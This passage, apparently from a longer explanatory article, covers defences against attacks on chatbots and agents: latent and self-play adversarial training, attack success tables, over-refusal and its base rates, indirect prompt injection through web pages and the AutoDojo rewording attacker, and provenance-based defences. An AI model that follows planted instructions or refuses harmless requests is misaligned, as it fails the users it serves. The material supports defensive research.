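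Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defence against failures nobody has found yet. Many different prompts may push the activations in the same harmful direction, so a defender who protects against that direction doesn't have to find each prompt. Tseng and colleagues suggest using the same method to find attacks in Go with less computation.

Also in 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues made the changes to a chatbot's word vectors, at the point where text enters the network. They aimed to make the model keep refusing harmful requests, whereas FreeLB and SMART had altered word vectors to improve ordinary accuracy. The training also included ordinary conversations so that the model did not learn to refuse everything.

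Both methods bring back ε, and the right limit is still hard to choose. A small shift in the activations may match no possible text, in which case the model learns to resist something that cannot happen. A real attack may also shift the activations by more than ε. The size of a shift means little by itself, because a network can make its activations larger, as some did in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments.

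### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Another approach is to train one language model to write attacks and another to resist them. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer, and the defender earns one for responding safely and usefully. Both keep learning, so the attacks change as the defence improves. This is closer to the nine rounds in Go than to KataGo's original self-play, because one side specialises in finding the other's failures.

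*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares a model before and after such training, and also compares it with Self-RedTeam, an earlier self-play method. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write readable prompts without access to the target's weights, while GCG uses gradients. The last attacker in the table was trained in the game.

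| Model under attack | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| New method, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame greatly reduced the success of readable prompts, its main target. It did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, and a quarter of those attacks still worked. Training on one style of attack thus gave some protection against another, but less.

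PAIR, TAP and GCG adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But they are general methods that predate this defence. In Go, the decisive results came from opponents trained from an early stage against the finished program. Several defences that had looked strong against older attackers then failed. A comparable test for a chatbot would train a new attacker against the final model and report how its success rate grows with the amount of computation used.

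### Wrongful refusals

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is as useless as the image classifier that always answers "cat". Testing only with harmful requests would not reveal this problem, so developers also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless ones.

Such refusals are often a form of over-sensitivity. A model that tells someone how to stop a computer program should also answer when they write "kill" instead of "stop", since the meaning is the same. But it may refuse if it was trained on many harmful requests containing "kill". The same mistake can also look like over-stability, as when someone rewrites a harmful request until it is harmless and the model still refuses.

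Ziegler and colleagues' filter shows how large the problem can be. Their test set had 2,447 snippets with injuries and about 97,600 without. The final classifier caught all but two of the injuries but also blocked 24.5% of the harmless snippets, or about 23,900, which is roughly ten false alarms for every injury caught. The strict threshold caused this high rate, not adversarial training, since the rate was 25.5% before that training.

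The false alarms did little damage in that project because the story generator could try again. The filter rejected 50% to 60% of the proposed sentences, so the system needed a little over two attempts on average, and raters hardly noticed a difference in quality. A chatbot can also try a different answer if a filter blocks its first one, but if the filter blocks the question, the user gets no answer.

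Harmful requests are usually much rarer than harmless ones, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 9,990 harmless ones, about ten times the total number of harmful requests. A fall in attack success from 45% to 7% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the same model's rate of wrongful refusals changed.

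### Instructions hidden in web pages

Attackers can also reach an AI agent through the web pages and emails it reads. They put instructions in the text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An agent that follows such instructions is over-sensitive in the sense of the earlier tests, because text that should not affect its actions changes them.

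One defence is a detector that looks for suspicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests such defences with a program that keeps rewording an injected instruction, without changing its meaning, until it gets past the defence. The paper recommends trying adversarial training on the reworded instructions, which would make a detector recognise more varied attacks. But the program can then run again against the retrained detector, so the attacker can always adapt to the latest defence, as in Go and in the adaptive tests of image defences.

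CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that held up best in *AutoDojo*, restrict where the inputs to an agent's actions may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if a user asks an agent to read a web page and email a summary to a colleague, the system could require the address to come from the user or the user's contacts. An instruction on the page to send the summary elsewhere would then fail however the attacker worded it.

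Such restrictions limit what the agent can do instead of improving its judgment, so an attacker gains nothing by endlessly rewording an attack. They cannot stop every attack, however. If the user asks the agent to pay the amount shown on an invoice, the agent has to take the amount from the invoice, and a false amount would satisfy the rule. A restriction could also block legitimate tasks, just as a chatbot can wrongly refuse a legitimate request.

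*AutoDojo* reports one run of each test because the tests are expensive, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. A single success still shows that an attack on a given defence is possible.

### NIST's draft taxonomy

On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy. It classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to mitigate them. Its keywords include four broad kinds of attack: evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse.

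Those headings separate cases that a single value of ε cannot describe. The Go attack is an evasion attack on a finished program. The attacker wants to win, can make any legal move, and has gray-box knowledge of the network. Someone who hides instructions in a web page also attacks a finished system, but controls only part of what the agent reads and may know nothing about the model. Adversarial training is a mitigation that developers apply before the system is finished, when they don't yet know which of these attackers will appear.

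The 2025 edition already treated generative systems such as chatbots separately from predictive ones such as image classifiers. NIST (2026) announced that the new draft focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", where the previous edition used "AI".

NIST has also argued against relying on a fixed defence. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to NIST, the new proof supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems. KataGo's developers were already doing roughly this when they added positions from each new attack to the training. Their experience suggests that updates can quickly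 make known attacks fail, but that each update may work only until someone trains the next opponent.
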